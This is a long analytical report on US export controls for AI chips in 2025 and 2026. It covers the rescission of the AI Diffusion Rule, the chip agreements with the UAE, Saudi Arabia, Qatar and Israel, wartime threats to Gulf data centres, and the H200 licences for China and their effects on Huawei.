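On 13 May 2025, BIS promised in a press release to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and replace it. A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The controls from 2022 and 2023 also remained in force, including the licence requirements for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

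BIS's promise not to enforce the rule left exporters in an odd legal position. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether BIS could suspend the rule this way. In its decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation is itself a rule, which the agency must send to Congress before it can take effect. BIS had not sent its promise to Congress.

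The GAO can't make an agency enforce a rule, and Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect. Pillsbury (2026) still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view.

BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission did not take effect until 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the controls on model parameters. BIS kept the exception for companies that make or store chips and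 servers, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS used that reach straight away to require licences for Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia.

BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have slowed smuggling, pushed anyone towards Huawei or persuaded governments to offer assurances. We can only calculate which projects would have exceeded them. A national operator's limit for 2027 would have covered about an eighth of the 2.5 million H100-equivalents planned for Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. A universal operator could have built the whole project only if it had about 36 million H100-equivalents worldwide, more than existed in the world at the end of 2025.

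## How has the United States granted chips to Gulf states since 2025?

The Trump administration replaced the formula with negotiation. On 15 May 2025, two days after saying that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Agreements with Saudi Arabia and Qatar followed. In each case, the two governments first agree on a framework in which the buyer's country promises security measures and investment in the United States. BIS then approves a certain number of chips for particular companies and monitors whether those companies keep to the conditions. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy".

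BIS could bargain because all three countries were in group D:4, so AI chips going there had needed a licence since 2023. Officially, BIS presumed that it would approve these licences. However, the United States had blocked large exports to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

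### The agreement with the Emirates

The May 2025 agreement centres on a campus of data centres outside Abu Dhabi, with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full capacity could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building the campus. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's partners in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank (Gulf Today, 2025).

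The US Department of Commerce's official announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the campus's compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. It promises "know your customer" checks, which require operators to find out who is really renting their chips. It doesn't specify the number of chips.

Freifeld's Reuters report, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, cites unnamed officials for the figure most people quote. They said a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The officials warned that the terms could still change and that opposition was growing inside the US government.

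Half a million chips a year would have made the Emirates one of the world's largest hosts of compute. The processor in the GB300, Nvidia's best product in late 2025, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 500,000 of them equal 1.25 million H100s, or about a tenth of all AI compute sold worldwide in 2025.

### What BIS licensed

The licences that followed appear to have been much smaller. BIS issued the first ones later in 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It didn't publish the number of chips, and PC Gamer, citing Bloomberg, reported that none were specifically for G42. The approval came after the Emirates had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to TechInformed.

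G42 got its own approval on 19 November 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the statement doesn't list.

Even the size of these licences is uncertain, because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module with two AI processors on it, while many people use it for a single processor. The power supply of the first part of Stargate UAE offers a rough check. It is 200 megawatts, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that G42's licence covered the chips for this first phase. At OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent:

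- 35,000 single processors are 88,000 H100-equivalents and need about 96 megawatts.
- 35,000 modules are 175,000 H100-equivalents and need about 193 megawatts.

The second reading fits the site better, but the first is also possible because American companies may be filling part of it with chips under their own licences.

On either reading, the licence wasn't a dramatic break with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it replaced. It allowed well over the rule's cap of 49,900 H100s for the whole country, but the rule would also have let an approved national operator have 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. So G42 could have bought a similar amount under the old rule if it had met the security conditions. Both policies also gave most of the compute to American operators.

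### From a licence to a status

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the Emirates ahead of its neighbours, from country group D:4 to A:5, which includes the closest US partners. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the country's military partnership with the United States, including its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

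Such a move would normally end the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS didn't want to go that far, so it wrote a separate requirement for the Emirates and then exempted certain buyers. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these buyers receive AI chips without a licence:

- agencies of the UAE government, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
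- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, though BIS says it intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund for AI. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some newspapers' descriptions of the whole country as licence-free. Listed buyers are still subject to the older rules on dangerous end uses and end users, and to the November 2026 rule on remote access.

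The exemption is still much more generous than the previous year's licence because it sets no limit on the number of chips. A licence can also impose conditions, whereas the July rule lists no security or reporting duties for the AI chips that G42 buys without a licence. Such duties now depend on the agreement between the governments and on the threat of removal from the list.

If G42 and Core42 haven't become US companies by 6 April 2027, they have to apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define a US company, so they might need an American headquarters, an American parent or different shareholders. June Park, a political economist who spoke to EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. Other companies can also apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national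 security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help to review export licences, have no formal role in the decision.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

Saudi Arabia started on equal terms with the Emirates but now has narrower access. Saudi Arabia's Humain has a licence, which BIS can revoke. Park points to the Emirates' closer defence ties with the United States and to the American export control officer stationed there, and says it isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. The two countries don't clearly differ in their ties to China. The Chinese company Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but Emirati state funds still invest in China.

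On 23 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers.

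The Wall Street Journal contrasts Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that each of the other two states got in 2025, but most of Qatar's chips are for American operators. It is fairer to compare the national companies, with 100,000 chips for QAI over about two years and 35,000 for G42 in a single licence that it expected to outgrow. If all 300,000 of Qatar's chips were as fast as a GB300 processor, they would equal 750,000 H100s, which at the recent growth rate would be only about 0.25% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028. Newer chips could make that share several times as large.

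A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners would install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. This is a company plan rather than a government permission. Israel is in D:4 but also in A:6, the second group of US partners, so most buyers there don't need a licence. JNS's *NVIDIA to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs across Israeli AI data centers* describes the project as commercial and reports no direct government participation. According to CNA's *Nvidia says more than 200,000 GPUs to be deployed at AI sites*, the partners are four cloud companies, one of which, SDS AI, is adding 30,240 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips during 2027.

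The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Israel's chip purchases. Now that the rule has ended, Israeli companies can order chips without their government having to offer Washington anything. In that respect, Israel gained more from the rule's end than the Gulf states did.

### Promised, licensed and delivered

News reports often put these numbers side by side as if they measured the same thing. They don't:

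| Number of chips | Destination | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 a year | UAE | A draft agreement, as unnamed sources described it |
| 100,000 | UAE | An early expectation for the first phase of Stargate UAE |
| 35,000 | UAE | A licence for one company, G42 |
| 35,000 | Saudi Arabia | A licence for one company, Humain |
| 300,000 through 2028 | Qatar | A commitment by the US government to authorise exports |
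| Over 200,000 by 2030 | Israel | A plan by Nvidia and its partners |
| A "first batch" | UAE | A delivery of unknown size |

The first delivery of chips is the best-documented sign that the Emirati agreement is working. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first advanced chips had arrived and more were coming, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). This was a year after the agreement and almost six months after G42's licence. The 2025 draft would already have allowed the country more than 500,000 chips by then.

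Slow licensing probably delayed G42 somewhat in late 2025, but construction would have limited it soon afterwards, so the gap doesn't show that Washington held back half a million chips that were ready to ship. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still only "almost finished" in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Five hundred thousand GB300 processors would need nearly 1.4 gigawatts, about seven times as much.

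Estimates of how quickly compute is spreading should count only chips that have been delivered. Adding up the promises in the table would overstate the number of chips in the Gulf at the end of 2026 by well over a million.

### What the buyers gave

One concession made in return for the chips was a break with Chinese suppliers. G42 divested from Huawei, and Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and not hedging. This is probably the hardest concession to reverse, since a company that fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips and software can't easily switch back. G42 gave up less than it might seem, because Huawei had few AI chips to offer.

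Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture" of its clusters, which would let American officials see whether anyone was using them improperly. If it works as Helberg described, it would give officials more information than periodic reports from the company. But in February G42 had only agreed to build it, and its value depends on details that neither government has published, such as whether officials would see the customers' names or only the chips' locations.

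The investment promises involve the most money and are the hardest to check. In the draft that Freifeld described, G42 had to build a similar facility in the United States for each one in the Emirates. BIS said in July 2026 that the Emirates had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments. Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, for a total of 80 megawatts, less than half of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Al Otaiba (2025) *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* describes the bargain as including investments in chip factories, energy and critical minerals. Without a public definition of "matching", nobody outside the two governments can say whether the Emirates has kept its promise.

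The headline totals deserve even less weight, because such totals usually combine new money with trade and with investments that would have happened anyway. The Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Qatar's economic partnership is supposedly worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual GDP.

### Plans for a general policy

In March 2026 the administration considered extending this kind of bargain to the whole world. A draft rule, which BIS never issued, would have made large chip exports to any country depend on security promises and investment in the United States. Its reach would have been similar to that of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it would have used negotiated terms instead of caps.

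The draft would have put poorer countries such as Kenya and Vietnam at a disadvantage, because they can't finance a data centre in New York in return for chips, as a sovereign fund in Abu Dhabi can. Close allies would also have had to offer something in return for chips that most of them could already buy freely. But under a general rule, every country would have known roughly what the US wanted and could have judged in advance whether the chips were worth it.

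The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, networking, models, security and applications for foreign customers. The government chooses some of the packages and supports them with diplomacy and, where the law allows, loans and guarantees. The companies still have to comply with export controls, including licence requirements. The programme may suit countries that have some money for AI but no company like G42 to build a data centre, because a hospital system or ministry can buy a working service without assembling the parts.

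### Objections to the Gulf agreements

The oldest objection is that the chips will help China. Fortune (2025) reported this worry in May, when the draft would have let G42 alone buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the agreement. Defenders answer that American companies will operate most of the compute, that BIS has an officer in the UAE and that G42 has cut its ties to Huawei.

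The reply is convincing on smuggling, because GB300s come in racks that weigh more than a tonne and would be hard to steal from a site that American engineers visit every day. It is less convincing on rental. A Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi through a subsidiary or an intermediary, and the operator would have to detect this when it checks its customers. A hyperscaler is easier to trust with those checks, since it answers to US law and risks its whole business, than a national company that may have diplomatic reasons to please a Chinese customer. Reserving two-thirds of Qatar's chips for American operators therefore improves security more than a promise by QAI to screen its tenants.

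Another objection concerns President Trump's family. EnterpriseAM reports that Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Democratic members of Congress have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. They promised to investigate if their party won Congress, and it won both houses in November 2026.

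The purchase creates an obvious conflict of interest, whether or not it changed a decision. The approvals also have ordinary explanations. The Emirates was already a major defence partner under President Biden, and Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same licence as G42 on the same day. But the matching licences don't rule out favouritism, because the Trump Organization also has property deals in Saudi Arabia, and only the Emirates received the special status of July 2026. Congressional subpoenas could show who asked for that status and when. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute doubts that an investigation would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depend on each other.

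Both objections are harder to settle because the United States has published neither the security conditions in G42's and Humain's licences nor the number of chips in the first licences of 2025. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential to protect companies' business information. That justifies withholding a customer's prices or floor plans, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the general security standard, which the AI Diffusion Rule set out publicly for every operator. If the standard were public, outsiders could judge whether it was adequate, and other governments would know what security measures to offer.

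### War

The agreements were based on the assumption that the main danger to the chips was theft. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities. Two data centres in the Emirates were "directly struck", the company said, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

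Cloud companies divide a region into zones, each with its own buildings and power, so that if a fire stops one zone, customers can still use copies of their data in another. This works well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit several. The strikes knocked out two of the Emirates' three zones at once. Later in March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again, and The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Amazon urged customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. In September, Amazon said it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones.

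Iran has also threatened the AI campus itself. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Iran had put 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates on its target list. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE and showed it on a map next to an air base that hosts American aircraft.

*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Emirates responded by redesigning the campus. Six unnamed sources told Reuters that planners now wanted a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defences. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

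Dispersing the compute would make it safer but less useful for training, which needs fast connections between chips. A dispersed Stargate UAE would therefore be better suited to serving customers in the region than to training the next leading model.

Modest protection against attack is affordable. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* quotes an estimate that walls and shielding for the servers add 5 to 7% to a data centre's cost. On a $30 billion project that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, which is worth paying if it reduces the expected damage by at least as much. But the estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels. It also excludes tunnels and missile defence, and walls do little against ballistic missiles.

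So far, the war has mostly slowed the Gulf's plans rather than stopped them. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE never paused. EnterpriseAM cites figures of about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity operating in the Middle East, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning. The planned capacity is the most doubtful. Just Security notes that even before the war, Saudi officials were talking more about applications and less about training new models, and an Emirati minister was describing a measured expansion that followed demand.

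An American company that loses a site in the Gulf can move its customers to another country, as Amazon did, but a government that runs public services on its own chips may have nowhere to move those services. The host government therefore bears more of the physical risk than the American company. Gulf officials have discussed a remedy called a "digital embassy", a data centre on foreign soil that stays under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in one in Luxembourg since 2019. A Gulf state that did the same would make its systems safer from drones, but it would need another government's consent to keep them running.

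## What happened when the United States allowed some sales to China?

The United States approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China in 2026, but the Chinese government kept most of them out. The Gulf states, by contrast, had wanted more chips than Washington would license. Supporters of the sales to China, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expected them to take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on American technology. Opponents expected them to shrink the American lead in compute. By December 2026 few of the chips had reached Chinese data centres, so neither side's predictions had come true to any great extent.

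### A weakened chip, banned and brought back

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits for China. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15% of an H100's. But it has more and faster memory than an H100, so it runs finished models better than you would expect from its TPP. The Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

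The reversal was partly a trade concession. China had cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia's sales had to resume before China would restart those shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

Nvidia gained little from the sales the United States allowed. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025. The US ban covered most of that quarter, so demand can't be judged from that figure. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, citing security risks, and sales hardly recovered.

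On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 is as fast as the H100, nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and has more memory than either. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes it as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China.

### The January 2026 rule

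The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a regulation the following month. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, doesn't. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer can't design a new one to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

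The rule caps shipments of each product to China at 50% of its American sales, measured in TPP. This is looser than it sounds, because the cap counts every American sale since the product's launch. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, three-quarters of them for use in the United States:

2,100,000 × 75% × 50% = 787,500 H200s

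IFP put the ceiling at up to a million chips, after allowing for errors in the sales data and adding AMD's chips. A cap based on current sales would have been far lower. Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s combined in the last quarter of 2025, since most customers had moved on to newer chips, and half of the American share of those sales would be under 9,000.

Before export, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The tests don't show where the chips go afterwards. They must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there first. The government collects its money by charging a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The detour is probably needed because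 the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS relies on customer checks to control who uses the chips. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its building, list any remote users from China and seven other countries, and confirm that no military user will get access. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS says it will routinely check what applicants certify. But American officials can't inspect a data centre in China unless the Chinese government lets them, so these conditions would be much harder to enforce there than in Abu Dhabi.

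### What Washington approved

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export control law to publish the licence records for China on 19 November 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

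BIS approved about a quarter of the requests. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approvals, and the Pentagon has identified all of them as having ties to the Chinese military. The January rule excludes military end users, but being on the Pentagon's list doesn't automatically make a company a military end user under export law.

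AMD's approved exports seem to exceed the rule's cap. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) describes approvals of about 75,000 AMD chips each for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi, or about 225,000 in all. IFP had estimated that the 50% cap would let AMD export only 29,600 MI325X chips, because it had sold so few in the United States. Either AMD's American sales were several times higher than outside estimates, or BIS approved more chips than AMD could legally ship.

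Reporters have also found weaknesses in the vetting. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had an address in an empty building near Beijing and owners with ties to a restricted investment firm. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that a university with close links to the Chinese military bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist.

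According to the same article, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft licence conditions in early 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, then presented the buyers' suggested changes to the government. The department said that agencies have long discussed conditions with licence applicants. Consulting buyers is reasonable for something like a reporting format, which only works if the buyer can follow it. It isn't public whether the buyers got any safeguards weakened.

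### What arrived

None of the approved H200s had been delivered by May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

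By then the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips first to run models. Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, whereas running a model makes fewer demands on the links between chips. The policy therefore lets in American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, and keeps a large market for Huawei.

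The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. But under the January rule, the US still presumed it would refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so the companies couldn't easily put the chips in Malaysia instead. Hong Kong was the obvious place that satisfied both governments, because US export rules treat it as part of China but it has its own customs border with the mainland.

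That may be why so many chips ended up there. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* put the number in storage at about 600,000. The figures for each stage are very different:

| Stage | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million from Nvidia and AMD | Licence records |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD | Licence records |
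| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed sources |
| Sold, August to October 2026 | Roughly 90,000 H200s | Nvidia's revenue, at $27,000 a chip |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each | One unnamed source |

The fourth row is a calculation. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter, and the reported price of an H200 there was around $27,000. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the reported sales. Nvidia may still own most of them and so not have counted them as sold, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile. Nvidia refers only to "limited shipments".

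If about 90,000 H200s reached users in China, they added about 3% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. Releasing the whole stockpile would add about 21%.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier. The board brought him back later that month, so the policy may have regained its best-known advocate.

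### The talks in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Mast published the licence records. A few days earlier, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The presidents announced no change to chip policy. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that neither the opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, though Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the trip that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions.

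A dispute over minerals could still affect the policy. Under the truce of 2025, the United States was to hold off new technology controls while China kept critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complain that the minerals are arriving too slowly, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new remote access restrictions. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A company planning to buy H200s therefore has to guess both whether it can pass BIS's checks and how the dispute over rare earths will turn out.

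### What each H200 costs American buyers

IFP's study of March 2026 is the most detailed attempt to work out what the sales could cost the United States. It starts from the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 uses six stacks of it, and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers can't produce any more, each new H200 takes the memory for three-quarters of a B200. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for an H200:

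0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion lost, for 1,979 trillion gained

The United States would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. For Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, the ratio would be close to 2.6.

IFP presents these as maximum losses, and the result depends on which input is scarcest. A B200 contains two processor dies, each about as large as the single die in an H200. If capacity to make dies were scarcest instead, each H200 would displace about half a B200, and the United States would lose only 1.1 times what China gained.

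The calculation also applies only to newly made chips, not to the H200s that Nvidia already had in stock in late 2025. Nvidia made around 250,000 more H200s in early 2026. At IFP's ratio, making them could have left American buyers with up to 187,500 fewer B200s, equivalent to about 425,000 H100s. If those H200s are now in a Hong Kong warehouse, nobody is using their compute.

China's gain affects the balance between the two countries more than the American loss does. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million, a ratio of about seven to one. Selling China a million H200s would cut that to just under five to one even if American buyers lost no chips. If American buyers lost as much for each chip sold as IFP's maximum estimate, the ratio would be a little over four to one. With the larger totals of late 2026 the ratio would change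 less, but China's gain would still matter more than the American loss. Someone who cares mainly about the American lead should therefore oppose selling China even the chips that American buyers don't want.

IFP also says that a million H200s would give China about four times as much compute as it could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That may be too low, because Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's. At recent growth rates, the world would buy 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Nvidia supplies around 60% of them, 4% of its output would be about 700,000. A million H200s would still exceed that, but by less than a factor of four.

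Nvidia hasn't publicly answered the study in detail. To get a licence under the January rule, it must certify that the exports would neither delay any American order nor divert factory capacity from American customers, so its official position has to be the opposite of IFP's. In November a spokesperson defended the sales more generally, saying that they were legal, that the reviews had taken more than half a year and that the volumes were limited. The certification is believable for old stock because demand for the H200 is weak, but it is much harder to believe for new chips, since Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to its next generation in March.

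### Letting American buyers order first

BIS can't see most of the contracts that would show whether American customers want to buy a chip at the Chinese price. For an H200, that price was $27,000. IFP found American online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, but some large buyers could reportedly get one for under $20,000.

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have required chipmakers to let American buyers order chips before selling them to China, on terms at least as good as those offered to Chinese buyers. If nobody in the United States had ordered the chips, that would have been fairly good evidence, rather than guesswork, that nobody there wanted them. The bill failed late in 2025, though the supply conditions in the January rule have the same aim. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. It was still before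 Congress in March 2026.

Giving American buyers the first chance to order would work well for finished chips, but it would do less about production, where IFP expects most of the harm. An American company might turn down an H200 because it wants a B200, then wait longer for the B200 because the memory it needed went into that H200. To prevent this, the law would also have to give American buyers priority for memory and factory capacity, and Nvidia doesn't control all of that.

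### Have the controls made Huawei stronger?

Huawei has gained customers. Huang says Nvidia's share of China's market for data centre AI chips has fallen from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

Both the US and Chinese governments have helped keep Nvidia out of the Chinese market. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, China kept most of the chips out, so Huawei's market stayed protected. Even if US export controls pushed China to develop its own chips, as ITIF argues, the events of 2026 suggest that lifting them no longer brings Nvidia's customers back.

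The ban on Nvidia's best chips also gives Huawei customers, while separate bans on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how much it can make. So far the second effect has been much larger. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% in the two years to 2028. If Nvidia's output rises 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would still grow by more than half over that period.

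Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice OpenAI's average, even though OpenAI's figure includes cooling. Cheap electricity can make up for that inefficiency, as Huang argues, but not for a shortage of chips. Epoch expects the site to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028, while the world's compute would roughly triple in that time at its recent growth rate. However, one site is a poor measure of China's total capacity, and China may prefer to spread its chips over many sites.

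Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation graphics card weak enough to need no licence, and the companies want it mainly for running models. Nvidia can't make nearly enough of them, and Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that buyers will get only about 1% of their orders in the next few months.

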